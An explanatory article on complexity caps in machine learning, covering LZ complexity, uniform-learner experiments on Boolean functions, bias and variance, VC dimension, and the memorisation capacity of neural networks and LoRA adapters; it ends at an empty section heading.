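# Capping the complexity of what a learner can learn: fitting the training data against variance in generalisation

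## What is a complexity cap?

In machine learning, a complexity cap is an upper limit on how complicated a function a learning algorithm may return. For example, a program that fits curves to data might be limited to polynomials of the third degree or lower, and one that builds decision trees might have to stop after four questions. The cap determines whether the algorithm can reproduce its training data and how many other functions, most of them wrong on other data, reproduce the training data equally well. Statistical learning theory, the main mathematical framework for machine learning, grew out of work on this trade-off by Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis around 1970. Deep neural networks have since raised a new puzzle, because they predict well even though they can represent almost any function and usually have no explicit cap.

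### Learning to classify

The simplest setting is binary classification, where every input gets one of two labels, 0 or 1. *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, 2026) uses a textbook example in which a conservation project puts a camera in a river and wants a program that counts the sea bass swimming past. Each photograph becomes an input of two numbers, the relative size of the main object and the average brightness of the picture. The label is 1 for a sea bass and 0 for anything else. People label a batch of photographs by hand, and a learning algorithm (a learner) turns the batch into a classifier, a function that assigns a label to every possible photograph, including those nobody has taken yet.

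The batch is the training sample, and m is the number of examples in it. The theory assumes that the examples come independently from one fixed but unknown probability distribution, and that future inputs will come from the same distribution. This assumption is more realistic for some problems than for others, and moving the camera to another river would violate it.

The learner searches only its hypothesis class, the set of functions it is allowed to return. In the fish example, each photograph is a point in a square, with size along one side and brightness along the other, and a classifier marks off the region that counts as sea bass. One hypothesis class contains every division of the square by a straight line. A larger one also includes quadratic curves, and a much larger one includes polynomials of every degree.

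Each function in the class has two error rates. Its training error is the share of the m training examples that it labels wrongly, which anyone with the sample can calculate. Its generalisation error is the share of new examples that it labels wrongly. The user of the classifier cares about generalisation error but can't calculate it directly from the sample.

"New" has two meanings in this literature. In most theorems, a new example is a fresh draw from the same distribution as the training data, so it may repeat a training example. In many experiments on small problems, it is an input that was not in the training data. Suppose there are 128 equally likely inputs, and a function gets all 64 training inputs right and 16 of the other 64 wrong. Its error is 25% on inputs outside the training data but 12.5% on fresh draws, because on average half of those draws are training inputs, which the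 function gets right.

### Boolean functions as strings of bits

Complexity is easier to study in Boolean functions than in functions on photographs, which nobody can list in full. A Boolean function takes n bits and returns one bit, its label for that input. There are 2^n possible inputs, and each can get either label, so there are 2^(2^n) different functions. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) use Boolean functions as a simple model of learning in general in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*. Most of their experiments take n = 7, which gives 128 inputs and 2^128 functions, about 3 × 10^38. A function called the target labels the inputs, and the learner sees some of these labels and has to predict the rest.

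Any such function can be written as a string by listing its labels with the inputs in ascending binary order. For n = 2 the inputs are 00, 01, 10 and 11, and the string 0110 stands for the function that returns 1 exactly when the two bits differ. For n = 7 the string has 128 bits. The order matters a little, as Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) point out in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, the preprint of the same study. A scrambled order would make simple functions look complicated, but a description that used it would also have to describe the scrambling, which takes extra bits.

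A learner needs some restriction to predict labels it hasn't seen. If it can return any function and sees 64 of the 128 labels, those labels fix 64 bits of the string and leave the other 64 free, so 2^64 functions, about 2 × 10^19, have zero training error. For any unseen input, exactly half of those functions give the label 1 and half give 0, so a perfect fit provides no information about the unseen labels. Something besides the data has to favour some functions over others. This is called inductive bias, and a complexity cap is one kind.

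### Measuring complexity

The standard measure of a string's complexity in algorithmic information theory is its Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that prints it. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it. A sequence of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity close to a million bits, because no program can do much better than to store the whole sequence and print it.

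The definition depends on the programming language, but switching languages changes the complexity of any string by at most a constant. This is because a program in one language can run in another through an interpreter, whose length does not depend on the string. The constant is negligible for very long strings, but it may not be for strings of 128 bits, and the theory does not give its size.

A worse problem is that no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity. To confirm that a program is the shortest one that prints a string, we would have to know whether any shorter program eventually prints it and stops, and there is no general method for determining whether a program stops. Experimenters therefore use a substitute.

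The substitute in the Boolean experiments is based on Abraham Lempel and Jacob Ziv's 1976 algorithm, which also underlies familiar methods of file compression. The algorithm reads a string from left to right and cuts it into words. Each word continues for as long as it repeats something that began earlier in the string, and ends at the first bit that breaks the repetition. Regular strings therefore produce fewer, longer words than irregular ones. Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, turned the word count into the measure used here, called LZ complexity. They average the word counts from reading the string forwards and backwards, then multiply by the base-2 logarithm of the string's length. They give strings of all zeros or all ones just the logarithm, because such a string is fully described by its repeated bit and its length.

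Three Boolean functions of four bits, each a string of 16 labels, show how it works. The logarithm of 16 is 4.

| String | What the function does | Words (forwards, backwards) | LZ complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0000000000000000 | always returns 0 | set by rule | 4 |
| 0101010101010101 | returns the last input bit | 3, 3 | 12 |
| 0110100010111001 | no evident rule | 7, 7 | 28 |

The alternating string splits into 0, 1 and the rest, because from the third bit onwards it only repeats itself. The irregular string splits into 0, 1, 10, 100, 0101, 1100 and a leftover 1. Counting zeros and ones would be a poor measure of complexity, because the alternating string has eight of each, roughly as a typical random string does, yet follows a trivial rule.

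LZ complexity has two known weaknesses. First, it detects little besides repetition, so it overrates the complexity of strings that follow another kind of rule. The standard example, which Dingle and colleagues mention, is the binary digits of π. A short program can print them, but a compressor treats them as random. Second, it gives complex strings scores that are too high. The irregular string in the table scores 28 although it has only 16 bits. Among 10^8 random strings of 128 bits, the highest score that Mingard and colleagues found for their preprint was 179, but the true Kolmogorov complexity of such a string cannot be much above 128. LZ scores are therefore best used to rank strings from simple to complex, because their units only loosely resemble bits. The ranking seems fairly reliable. On Boolean functions, it correlates well with quite different measures, such as the number of logical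 operations needed to write the function as a formula.

### Why almost every function is complex

How much a cap excludes depends on how many functions lie at each level of complexity, and a short counting argument gives the answer. There is one program of length zero (the empty one), there are two of length 1, four of length 2, and so on. The number of programs shorter than K bits is therefore

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(K−1) = 2^K − 1.

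A program prints at most one string, so fewer than 2^K strings have a complexity below K, whatever the programming language. Raising K by one bit doubles this bound.

The same argument applies to the 2^128 Boolean functions of seven bits. Fewer than 2^118 of them, or less than one in a thousand, have a description shorter than 118 bits. More than 99.9% are therefore nearly incompressible, with a shortest description at most ten bits shorter than the full table of labels. A function picked at random is very unlikely to be simple. Only two of the 2^128 strings, all zeros and all ones, have the lowest LZ score of 7. Mingard and colleagues therefore had to construct the simple targets for their experiments.

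The argument gives an upper limit on the number of simple strings but does not show that the actual number comes close to it. With an ideal compressor it would, and half of all functions would have the highest complexity, a quarter would be one bit below that, and an eighth two bits below. LZ complexity follows this pattern only approximately. The working rule in the literature is that the number of functions with complexity K grows as 2^K, so each bit added to a cap roughly doubles the hypothesis class.

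The same arithmetic shows how a cap can help a learner. The labels of 64 training inputs can form 2^64 patterns, and with no cap, some function fits each of them. A cap of 40 bits leaves fewer than 2^41 functions of seven bits, which can match fewer than one in eight million of those patterns. If the learner still finds a function under the cap that fits all 64 labels, the fit is unlikely to be a coincidence.

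### Hard caps and graded preferences

The cap, written K_M, is the highest complexity a function can have and still belong to the hypothesis class. With LZ complexity as the measure, the class consists of every function f with K(f) ≤ K_M. The target has complexity K_t, and much of the theory concerns how K_M compares with K_t. The learner does not normally know K_t.

Practitioners rarely cap LZ complexity itself. They cap something easier to control:

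- The degree of a polynomial. Degree 1 allows straight lines, degree 2 adds parabolas, and every further degree lets the curve bend once more.
- The depth of a decision tree, meaning the number of questions it may ask about an input before it must answer. On Boolean inputs of seven bits, a tree of depth 0 can only give the same answer every time, and trees of depth 7 can express all 2^128 functions.
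- The number of adjustable parameters in a model.

A function can be simple under one of these caps and complex under another. The parity function returns 1 when the number of ones in its input is odd. A very short program can compute it, but a decision tree has to test all seven bits. A depth limit of 6 therefore excludes parity, while allowing many functions that need much longer programs.

Parameter counts can be even more misleading. Sterkenburg gives the example of the sine curves sin(αx), which have a single parameter α. For suitable sets of points of any size, one can reproduce any labelling by choosing an α that makes the wave oscillate fast enough. In that sense, the class is as flexible as a class can be. Learning theorists therefore prefer to measure the flexibility of the whole class, most often by its VC dimension, rather than count the parameters needed to specify one member.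 A class with few members is inflexible even if each member is very complicated. A complexity cap works well as a restriction because complex functions far outnumber simple ones, so excluding them leaves a small class.

All of these are hard caps. They exclude any function above the limit, however well it fits the data, and don't favour simpler functions among those they allow. Mingard and colleagues imposed a hard cap directly. Their "K-learner" lets a learner produce functions as usual, measures the LZ complexity of each, and discards those above K_M.

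The alternative is a graded preference for simpler functions, which excludes none outright. One way to implement it is regularisation, which adds a penalty for complexity to the training error, so that a complex function is chosen only if it fits the data sufficiently better than a simple one. Another is to use a prior, a weight given to each function before any data arrive, with less weight on complex functions. A hard cap is the special case of a prior in which every function with complexity up to K_M has the same weight and every function above it has weight zero.

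The shape of the weights matters because the number of functions doubles with each extra bit of complexity. With equal weights under a hard cap, about half of the total weight falls on functions at the cap, so a learner that picks at random from the class will usually pick something about as complex as the cap allows. If the weight of each function halves with each extra bit, this cancels the doubling, and each level of complexity receives about the same total weight. Simple functions then keep a meaningful share of the weight, even though no function is forbidden.

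### Bias and variance

Statisticians have names for the two ways in which a badly chosen cap causes errors. Take the alternating string from the table as the target, the function that returns the last of four input bits. If the cap is 4, only two functions remain: always 0 and always 1. Each of them is wrong on half of all inputs, and no amount of extra data will help, because the class contains nothing better. Error of this kind, which comes from what the learner cannot express or systematically leans away from, is bias. (Inductive bias is a different notion. It is a preference among functions, and it can be a good or a bad one.)

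Without the cap, a learner given eight of the sixteen labels can return the target, but 255 other functions also fit those labels perfectly. Together, these 256 functions give every possible combination of answers on the other eight inputs. Which one the learner returns depends on which inputs were in the sample or where the search started, so another sample or another run would lead to a different function with different mistakes. Error that arises in this way is called variance.

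The variance in the example comes entirely from the number of functions that fit the training data, since every label is correct. Textbooks often explain variance by noise, which can also cause it when a flexible model fits random mistakes in the labels.

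## What happens as the cap is raised?

On a small enough problem, one can try every cap, list the functions it allows, and check how well those that fit the training data predict the remaining labels. Mingard and colleagues did this for Boolean functions with their K-learner, which discards every function with complexity above the cap, K_M. They also applied it to neural networks, but the results are easiest to interpret for a uniform learner, which picks at random, with equal probability, among the allowed functions that fit the training data best. Because this learner does not favour any of these functions, only the training data and the cap can explain why it predicts unseen labels better than chance, if it does.

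### How the experiment works

Mingard (2025), in *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, a doctoral thesis, writes the procedure out as an algorithm:

1. Choose a target function and pick some of its inputs at random as the training set. The other inputs are the test set.
2. Go through all functions, measure the LZ complexity of each, and discard those above K_M.
3. For each function that remains, record its training error and its error on the test set.
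4. Keep only the functions with the lowest training error that any of them achieves, and average their test errors.

The average in the last step is the expected error of a single random pick. If no allowed function fits the training data perfectly, the learner returns one of those that fit best. Test inputs never appear in the training set, so generalisation error in this experiment is error on unseen inputs.

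The smaller version of the experiment uses functions of five bits. There are 32 inputs, 16 of which are in the training set, and 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) functions. A computer can check every function, so the results are exact for the chosen training set. Without a cap, 2^16 = 65,536 functions fit the 16 training labels.

There are 2^128 functions of seven bits, too many to list. But if some allowed function fits the training data perfectly, the learner returns only perfect fits, so the other functions can be ignored. Mingard and colleagues therefore used a large training set of 100 inputs. This left 28 unseen inputs, so there were 2^28 perfect fits, about 268 million, and they listed them all. With the 64 training examples used in their other experiments, there would have been 2^64. But the larger training set also makes the problem easier, because the learner sees 78% of all labels instead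 of half.

This shortcut fails once the cap is low enough to exclude all 268 million perfect fits, because the learner then has to choose an imperfect one, which could be any function under the cap. In these cases, Mingard and colleagues used a sample of a million strings instead of a full count. They made each string by flipping one to nine labels of a starting function, which was the target, a constant function (all 0s or all 1s), or a random function with a lot of symmetry.

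A sample like this can miss the best function under the cap, so the true minimum training error may be lower than the one plotted. It also contains many near-copies of the target, which a fair draw from the class would rarely produce. The low-cap part of the seven-bit curves is therefore approximate, but the lowest cap that permits a perfect fit is exact because the list of perfect fits is complete. Mingard and colleagues say the sampled results looked qualitatively similar to the exact ones for five bits.

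### The four targets

The experiment used four kinds of target, and the table shows the five-bit versions. The last column follows from the LZ formula, which multiplies the average word count by 5 for strings of 32 labels.

| Target | String | What the function does | LZ complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 0011, eight times | returns the fourth of the five input bits | 20 |
| Complex | 01001111000111111110101111110100 | no evident rule | 42.5 |
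| Simple but rare | 1001, eight times | returns 1 when the last two input bits are equal | 20 |
| Parity | 01101001100101101001011001101001 | returns 1 when the number of ones is odd | 45 |

For seven bits, the simple target is 10011010 repeated sixteen times, which depends only on the last three input bits and has an LZ complexity of 42. The complex target is an irregular string of 128 labels. The other two targets, the repeated 1001 and parity, follow the same rules as before and have LZ complexities of 28 and 91.

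Mingard and colleagues chose the last two targets with neural networks in mind. The repeated 1001 has a low LZ complexity, yet five-bit networks with random weights never produced it in 10^8 attempts. Parity's output changes whenever any single input bit changes, and researchers have long debated whether networks can learn it. These difficulties don't affect the uniform learner, which treats two functions alike if they fit the training data equally well and both lie under the cap.

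Parity has a high LZ complexity score even though a very short program can compute it, because its string never settles into a repeating block. With five bits, it scores higher than the string chosen for having no pattern. This matters for the results because the cap limits the LZ score.

### From the lowest cap to the highest

Mingard and colleagues describe three regularities as K_M rises:

- While K_M is below the target's complexity K_t, the learner usually cannot reach zero training error.
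- From K_t upwards it can, and generalisation error is lowest when K_M equals K_t.
- Above K_t, the uniform learner's generalisation error grows roughly in a straight line with K_M, until it reaches one half when every function is allowed.

The simple five-bit target, which has sixteen labels of each kind, shows why. At the lowest possible cap, 5, the class contains only "always 0" and "always 1". If nine of the sixteen training labels are 0 and seven are 1, the learner returns "always 0", which gets seven training examples wrong, a training error of 44%. The unseen inputs then have seven labels of 0 and nine of 1, so the generalisation error is 56%, slightly worse than guessing. With eight training labels of each kind, the two constants tie, and the training and generalisation errors are both 50%.

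Raising the cap adds functions to the class and never removes any, so the minimum training error cannot rise. At the next possible score, 12.5, four more functions enter, each of which gives the same label to every input except the first or the last. The alternating string enters at 15. None of these functions equals the target, although one could by chance agree with it on a particular training set. Generalisation error can rise or fall at these low caps, depending on which imperfect function fits the sample best.

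When the cap reaches 20, the target enters the class, so the class is certain to contain a perfect fit. Mingard and colleagues found that a uniform learner could learn this simple function when the cap matched the function's complexity. The learner does well without having to recognise the target, because few other functions with scores of 20 or less agree with all sixteen training labels.

Raising the cap by one step already admits functions that are hard to rule out. One is the target with only its last label changed, from 1 to 0. Its string has an LZ complexity of 22.5, because the changed label adds one word when the string is read backwards. The altered function is wrong on a single input. Half of all possible training sets omit that input, and on those the function fits perfectly, so the learner is as likely to return it as to return the target. Each further step admits more functions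 of this kind, and most of the later ones are wrong on many inputs.

The highest cap allows all 65,536 perfect fits. They cover every combination of answers on the sixteen unseen inputs, so their average error on those inputs is exactly one half, whatever the target. A randomly picked fit gets eight of the sixteen wrong on average, with a standard deviation of two. With seven bits, it gets 14 of 28 wrong on average, with a standard deviation of 2.6, and the chance of picking the target itself is one in 268 million.

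The increase above K_t is roughly linear, but it cannot stay linear all the way to the maximum cap. Suppose a cap already admits 99% of the perfect fits. The error averages 50% over all of them, so the average over the admitted ones must be between 49.5% and 50.5%, and raising the cap further can hardly change it. Most functions have high scores that lie close together, so the curve has to level off before the cap reaches its maximum. Mingard and colleagues plotted a PAC bound, a theoretical limit on the error, next to the results, and it also rises and then flattens.

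The error does not fall again at high caps. Many large models show double descent, in which error peaks when the number of parameters is about equal to the number of training examples, then falls as more parameters are added. Mingard and colleagues point out that there is no reason to expect this in their plots, because they do not add parameters to a fixed model. Raising K_M instead changes the learner's inductive bias, and at the highest cap the learner has no bias.

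### How the targets differ

The three regularities hold best for simple targets. For the complex five-bit target, Mingard and colleagues conclude that no choice of training set or cap should make the function learnable. Once the cap reaches 42.5, high enough to include the target, the class also contains a great many other irregular strings, and sixteen labels are too few to tell them apart.

The rule that error is lowest at K_M = K_t probably fails for this target. Its string has 21 ones and 11 zeros, so "always 1" is wrong on 34% of inputs. With a typical training set, five or six of those eleven mistakes fall among the sixteen unseen inputs. A cap of 5, which allows only the two constant functions, would then give training and generalisation errors of about a third, and that generalisation error is clearly better than chance. If the target is unlearnable at its own complexity, as Mingard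 and colleagues say, a learner with the lowest cap does better than one with a cap of K_t. The rule is safer if it covers only caps that permit a perfect fit, among which the lowest tends to be the best.

The repeated 1001 has the same LZ complexity as the simple five-bit target, so both enter the class at a cap of 20, with the same competitors. The two targets should therefore be about equally easy for the uniform learner. Any difference must come from how many competitors happen to match each target on the training inputs. The networks, unlike the uniform learner, favour some functions over others, and they performed very differently on the two targets at this size, which is why the repeated 1001 is included. With seven bits and 100 training examples, Mingard reports good generalisation on the repeated 1001.

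The effect of a cap on learning parity depends on the size of the problem. With five bits, parity scores 45, which is so high that any cap that admits it also admits the complex string and everything simpler. The cap therefore does little to narrow the choice, and the learner has only 16 labels with which to choose among the remaining functions. With seven bits, Mingard reports that parity is learnable and suggests that the large training set may be part of the reason. Another likely reason is that a cap can also exclude many more of the alternatives. The seven-bit parity string scores 91, only about half of the highest score observed, 179, so a cap of 91 excludes nearly all seven-bit functions.

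### Limits of the evidence

Each curve comes from one training set, which Mingard and colleagues drew at random and kept fixed. The standard deviations in the plots measure how much the fitting functions differ from one another, not how much the curve would change with another training set. This may not matter much for most of the range, because the averages cover very many functions. It matters more near K_t, where only a few functions fit and a single unlucky gap in the training set can allow a wrong one to fit. The code is public, and the five-bit experiment is small enough to repeat with many training sets.

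The domains are also tiny. In the article's *Peer Review File*, one referee called a setting with seven Boolean variables and a small network "extremely unrealistic", while another preferred a toy problem that is tractable and finely controllable. The authors replied that 2^128 functions is still an enormous number, and that their network can easily be made to overfit, which is what they wanted to study. The criticism is stronger against their conclusions about networks than against their results for the uniform learner, which come from counting. But the counts depend on the size of the domain, as parity shows, and nobody can list the functions on a set of photographs to check whether the same curve appears there.

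The straight line describes how the plot looks. Mingard and colleagues give no fitted slope for it, and there are few points to fit. Five-bit LZ scores move in steps of 2.5, so there are only eleven different caps from the simple target at 20 to parity at 45. Seven-bit scores move in steps of 3.5.

The horizontal axis uses LZ scores, which are not literal bits, and the scale is most stretched at the top. A line that is straight against LZ complexity would therefore bend upwards against true Kolmogorov complexity. This does not affect the finding that error increases with the cap, but it does affect the claim that the increase is proportional.

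It is also unclear how much the results would change under another measure of complexity. Mingard, Rees and colleagues, in *Supplementary Information*, argue that the choice should not greatly affect the general pattern of their results, since several measures agree well on Boolean functions. But an individual target's place in the complexity ranking can still change a lot. Mingard also measures complexity by the shortest formula in disjunctive normal form, a list of conditions on the input bits joined by "or". On that measure, parity is the most complex function. With seven bits it needs 64 conditions that each mention all seven inputs, or 448 mentions in total. A cap on formula length would allow parity only after every other function, and a uniform learner would then predict the remaining labels no better than chance, even after seeing 100 of the 128.

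## When can a capped learner fit its training data exactly?

If every training label is correct, a learner with a cap of K_t or more can always fit the data exactly, because its class contains the target. Wrong labels remove this guarantee, since the target doesn't match them. A lower cap can also be enough, if a simpler function within that cap agrees with the target on every training input.

Let K' be the lowest cap at which some function in the class fits the training sample exactly. With correct labels, K' cannot exceed K_t. The gap between them depends on the sample.

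### Why a lower cap can be enough

Take a target that returns 1 on 13 of the 128 seven-bit inputs, scattered irregularly, and 0 on the other 115. There are about 2 × 10^17 ways to place the 13 ones, so most such targets take close to 58 bits to describe. But if a training sample of 16 inputs contains none of the 13, all its labels are 0, and the constant function "always 0" fits it. The first input avoids the ones with probability 115/128, the second with probability 114/127, and so on, so the probability that all 16 do is

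115/128 × 114/127 × … × 100/113 ≈ 0.16.

For about 16% of samples, then, K' is 7, the lowest LZ score there is. The constant function fits these samples but gets 13 of the 112 unseen inputs wrong. Such samples quickly become rare as the training set grows:

| Training inputs | Samples with only zeros |
|---|---|
| 8 | 41% |
| 16 | 16% |
| 32 | 1.9% |
| 64 | 0.006% |

Adding training examples can only rule functions out, so K' never falls as a sample grows. Every function simpler than the target disagrees with it on at least one input. Once the sample includes such an input for each of these functions, none of them fits, and K' equals K_t. This must happen by the time the sample includes all 128 inputs.

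K' usually reaches K_t much sooner, and it stays below K_t for a long time only if some simpler function is almost right. A function that disagrees with the target on half of all inputs has only about a one in a thousand chance of fitting ten examples. But suppose the target returns 1 only on the last of the 128 inputs, which gives it an LZ complexity of 17.5. The simpler function that always returns 0 is wrong only on that input, so it fits every sample that omits it. Half of all samples of 64 inputs omit it, as do 22% of samples of 100.

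### Fitting arbitrary labels

If the labels are arbitrary, such as those chosen by coin tosses, there may be no target under the cap. Whether the learner can fit them then depends on how many labellings its class can produce. Each function produces one of the 2^m possible labellings of m inputs, so a class of 2^K functions produces at most 2^K of them, a fraction of at most 2^(K−m). With K = 90 and m = 100, the class can fit at most one labelling in 1,024.

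A class needs at least 2^m functions to fit every labelling of m distinct inputs, but that many may not be enough, because functions that differ only outside the sample give it the same labels. For example, 2^64 of the Boolean functions on seven bits return 0 whenever the first input bit is 0. None of them can fit a sample where such an input has label 1.

The bound weakens quickly if the learner may make mistakes. With one mistake allowed, each function covers 101 labellings of 100 inputs, which are its own and the 100 that differ from it in one place. The bound for K = 90 rises from one in 1,024 to about one in ten. With two mistakes allowed, each function covers 5,051 labellings, and the bound exceeds one, so it no longer rules anything out. A class that can fit almost no random labelling perfectly might therefore still fit every labelling with at most two mistakes.

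### Shattering and VC dimension

When a class contains infinitely many functions, we can still count the labellings they produce on a finite set of points. For example, a threshold function on the number line returns 1 for every number at or above some threshold t and 0 for every number below it. There are infinitely many threshold functions, but they produce only 101 labellings of 100 distinct points, because each labelling depends only on which points lie below t.

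A class shatters a set of points if its functions can label the points in every possible way. Its VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set it shatters. Threshold functions have VC dimension 1. They shatter any single point but cannot shatter two, because none of them labels the left point 1 and the right point 0.

For straight lines in the plane, where either side of the line may count as 1, the VC dimension is 3. If three points don't lie on one line, a straight line can separate any one of them from the other two, or leave all three on the same side, which gives all eight labellings. Four points always have a labelling that no line can produce:

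- If one point lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, no line separates it from all three corners.
- If the points are the corners of a four-sided figure with no dents, no line separates one diagonal pair from the other.
- If three of the points lie on one line, no other line separates the middle one from the two beside it.

*VC Theory Overview* (Skalse, 2023) gives a VC dimension of n + 1 for linear classifiers in n dimensions, 2^n for the class of all Boolean functions of n bits, and infinity for the class of all convex regions. It also states that a finite class has a VC dimension of at most the base-2 logarithm of its size, so a class of 2^K functions cannot shatter more than K points.

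The definition of VC dimension requires only that the class shatter some set of the given size. Lines cannot shatter three collinear points, but their VC dimension is still 3. A class can also fit some samples larger than its VC dimension. A line can separate a million points if all the points with one label lie on one side of it and the rest lie on the other. But such labellings are a tiny share of the total. Lines can produce at most 9,902 of the roughly 10^30 labellings of 100 points.

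Even if the class contains a function that fits, the learner may not find it. Skalse notes that for some classes of finite VC dimension, finding a fitting function can be NP-complete, so no known method does it efficiently in all cases. The experiments with the uniform learner avoided this problem by listing the functions.

### When a perfect fit is evidence

A perfect fit is evidence that the labels follow a rule only to the extent that the class could have failed to fit them. The class of all functions can fit any 100 labels. A class of 2^90 functions has at most a 1 in 1,024 chance of fitting 100 labels chosen by coin toss, so if it fits the training labels, they probably follow a rule that the class can at least approximate.

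Sterkenburg calls the corresponding guarantee "what you see is what you get". If the VC dimension is small compared with the number of training examples, with high probability the training error of every function in the class is close to its error on fresh draws. A high training error then suggests that the class contains no good function and that the user should try another class.

The guarantee describes how often samples are misleading, not how likely a particular sample is to be misleading. Sterkenburg points out that going from one to the other takes a further argument. One option, from the statistician Ronald Fisher, is to reason that either the two errors are close or something exceptional has happened, and to dismiss the second possibility.

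### Neural networks and random labels

By this standard, a perfect fit by a typical neural network is weak evidence. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR10, which has 50,000 training photographs in ten categories. They replaced every label with a random one and left the training settings unchanged. A small version of the Inception network, with 1.65 million parameters, still reached 100% accuracy in training, but only 9.78% on test photographs, about as good as guessing. With the true labels, the same network also reached 100% in training but got 85.75% of the test photographs right.

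Other networks did nearly as well on random labels, and a larger Inception network fitted 95.20% of about a million random labels from ImageNet's 1,000 categories. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) concludes that these networks do not have a simple hypothesis class, even in effect, because if they did, training error on the random labels should have been high.

Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d parameters can produce any labelling of n points with d coordinates each. A CIFAR10 photograph has 3,072 numbers, so about 103,000 parameters are enough for any labelling of the 50,000 photographs. The small Inception network had sixteen times as many.

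In their supplement, Mingard and colleagues say this capacity to fit random labels is unsurprising, because researchers already knew that networks could express very complicated functions. They are more surprised that stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, finds such functions so easily by adjusting the parameters in many small steps. Random labels lengthened training only by a small factor. Weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, prevented the AlexNet network from fitting the random labels, but Inception still fitted them.

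Fitting random labels requires a network to store information that doesn't help with new examples. In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) propose a measure that separates such information from information that generalises. It estimates how much predictive structure a model has extracted from its training data, and is near zero for random labels.

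### How many bits a network can store

The random CIFAR10 labels contain about 166,000 bits, only a tenth of a bit for each parameter of the small Inception network, so the experiment did not find the limit of what a network can memorise. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, looked for that limit in small language models with the GPT-2 architecture. They trained the models on sequences of 64 tokens, the units of text that a language model reads, with each token picked at random from 2,048 possibilities. Each token therefore carries 11 bits, and each sequence carries 704. The sequences share no pattern, so a model can predict one better than chance only if it has stored information about it. They measured memorisation as the number of bits in the data minus the number needed to encode the data using the trained model's predictions.

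Models memorised small datasets completely. As the datasets grew, the number of memorised bits levelled off at a limit roughly proportional to the number of parameters. This limit averaged 3.51 bits per parameter for models with 16-bit parameters. A model with 6.86 million parameters stored about 25 million bits, the equivalent of 36,000 sequences.

The labelling count sets an upper limit on such figures. A network with p parameters of 16 bits each has at most 2^(16p) possible settings, so it can express at most that many functions and store at most 16 bits per parameter. The measured capacity is less than a quarter of this limit. Switching to 32-bit parameters doubled the limit but raised the average measured capacity only to 3.83 bits per parameter. Morris and colleagues regard their figures as lower bounds, because training may not find the best parameters.

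Other set-ups give different rates. The classical result for single-layer networks, which Morris and colleagues cite, is 2 bits per parameter. Such a network with p parameters has a VC dimension of p, but can still produce half of all labellings of 2p points in general position. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines the estimate of 3.6 bits for random data with an earlier estimate of about 2 bits for synthetic facts to give a range of 2 to 4. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only about 0.78 bits per parameter for small transformers trained on random labels. Capacity also grew roughly in proportion to the number of parameters in that study, so the proportionality seems more reliable than any particular rate.

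### When low-rank fine-tuning runs out of room

Engineers often set a cap of this kind when they adapt a language model to new data. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), they freeze the original weights and train a small adapter. For a weight matrix W, the adapter consists of two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to W. If W has d_in columns and d_out rows, an adapter of rank r has r(d_in + d_out) trainable parameters. A rank-2 adapter can make any change that a rank-1 adapter can, so raising the rank adds functions to the class without removing any, as raising K_M does.

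Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, repeated the random-token experiment with adapters. On a model with 2.2 million parameters, most LoRA adapters stored between 2.0 and 3.4 bits per trainable parameter, compared with 3.95 when they trained the whole model. They also trained a rank-1 adapter with 550,000 parameters on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small pretrained language model. After 16,000 training steps, it had stored the following shares of the data:

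| Random sequences | Bits in the data | Share stored |
|---|---|---|
| 800 | 0.56 million | 98% |
| 1,600 | 1.13 million | 93% |
| 3,200 | 2.25 million | 54% |
| 6,400 | 4.51 million | 0% |

The adapter stopped fitting its training data exactly somewhere between 1,600 and 3,200 sequences, or between about 2 and 4 bits per parameter. It could have learned something from 6,400 sequences and still scored 0%, because only improvements beyond a uniform guess count as stored. The original model expects ordinary text, so it predicts random tokens much worse than a uniform guess would, and the adapter never beat a uniform guess on any of the 6,400. Storage also rose with longer training, from 2.22 to 2.53 bits per parameter when Tan and colleagues continued the run with 3,200 sequences to 64,000 steps.

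The number of parameters is only a rough guide to an adapter's capacity. On the small model, an adapter on the attention layers, which combine information from different positions in the text, stored 2.03 bits per parameter. One of about the same size on the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, stored 3.06.

An adapter may also fail to fit data that it has the capacity to fit. Xu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *How LoRA Remembers?*, trained adapters to reproduce long texts. With ordinary fine-tuning, an adapter on Llama 3.1 8B got 27.4% of the tokens right at rank 1 and 94.7% at rank 16, as one would expect if capacity were the limit. But on Qwen3 8B, even a rank-128 adapter got only 40.0% right. When Xu and colleagues concentrated the training on tokens to which the model still gave a probability below one half, an adapter of the same rank got 100% right, so ordinary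 training had failed to find a perfect fit that was possible at that rank.

On data with real patterns, adapters seem to run out of capacity more gradually. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) compared ranks from 1 to 512 on instruction-following and reasoning data. High-rank adapters learned as fast as full fine-tuning. Low-rank adapters kept pace at first, then fell behind but kept improving slowly. The lower the rank, the sooner they fell behind. On data that are hard to compress, even high-rank adapters can do much worse than full fine-tuning. In one test in *Directional Optimization Asymmetry in Transformers* (2025), the loss of a rank-256 adapter exceeded the theoretical minimum by 3.15 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), while full fine-tuning exceeded it by 1.47.

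Comparing the information in the training data with the adapter's capacity can help predict when a low rank is enough. *Bits That Count* (2026) reports that capacity limits, measured in bits of predictive information, robustly predict when methods such as LoRA will do worse than full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines applied similar reasoning to reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for solving problems correctly. If each attempt provides about one bit, 32 attempts at each of 10,000 mathematics problems provide about 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter for Llama 3.1 8B has about 3 million parameters, which should be more than enough, and it did as well as full fine-tuning in the experiments.

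## Why is error lowest when the cap matches the target?

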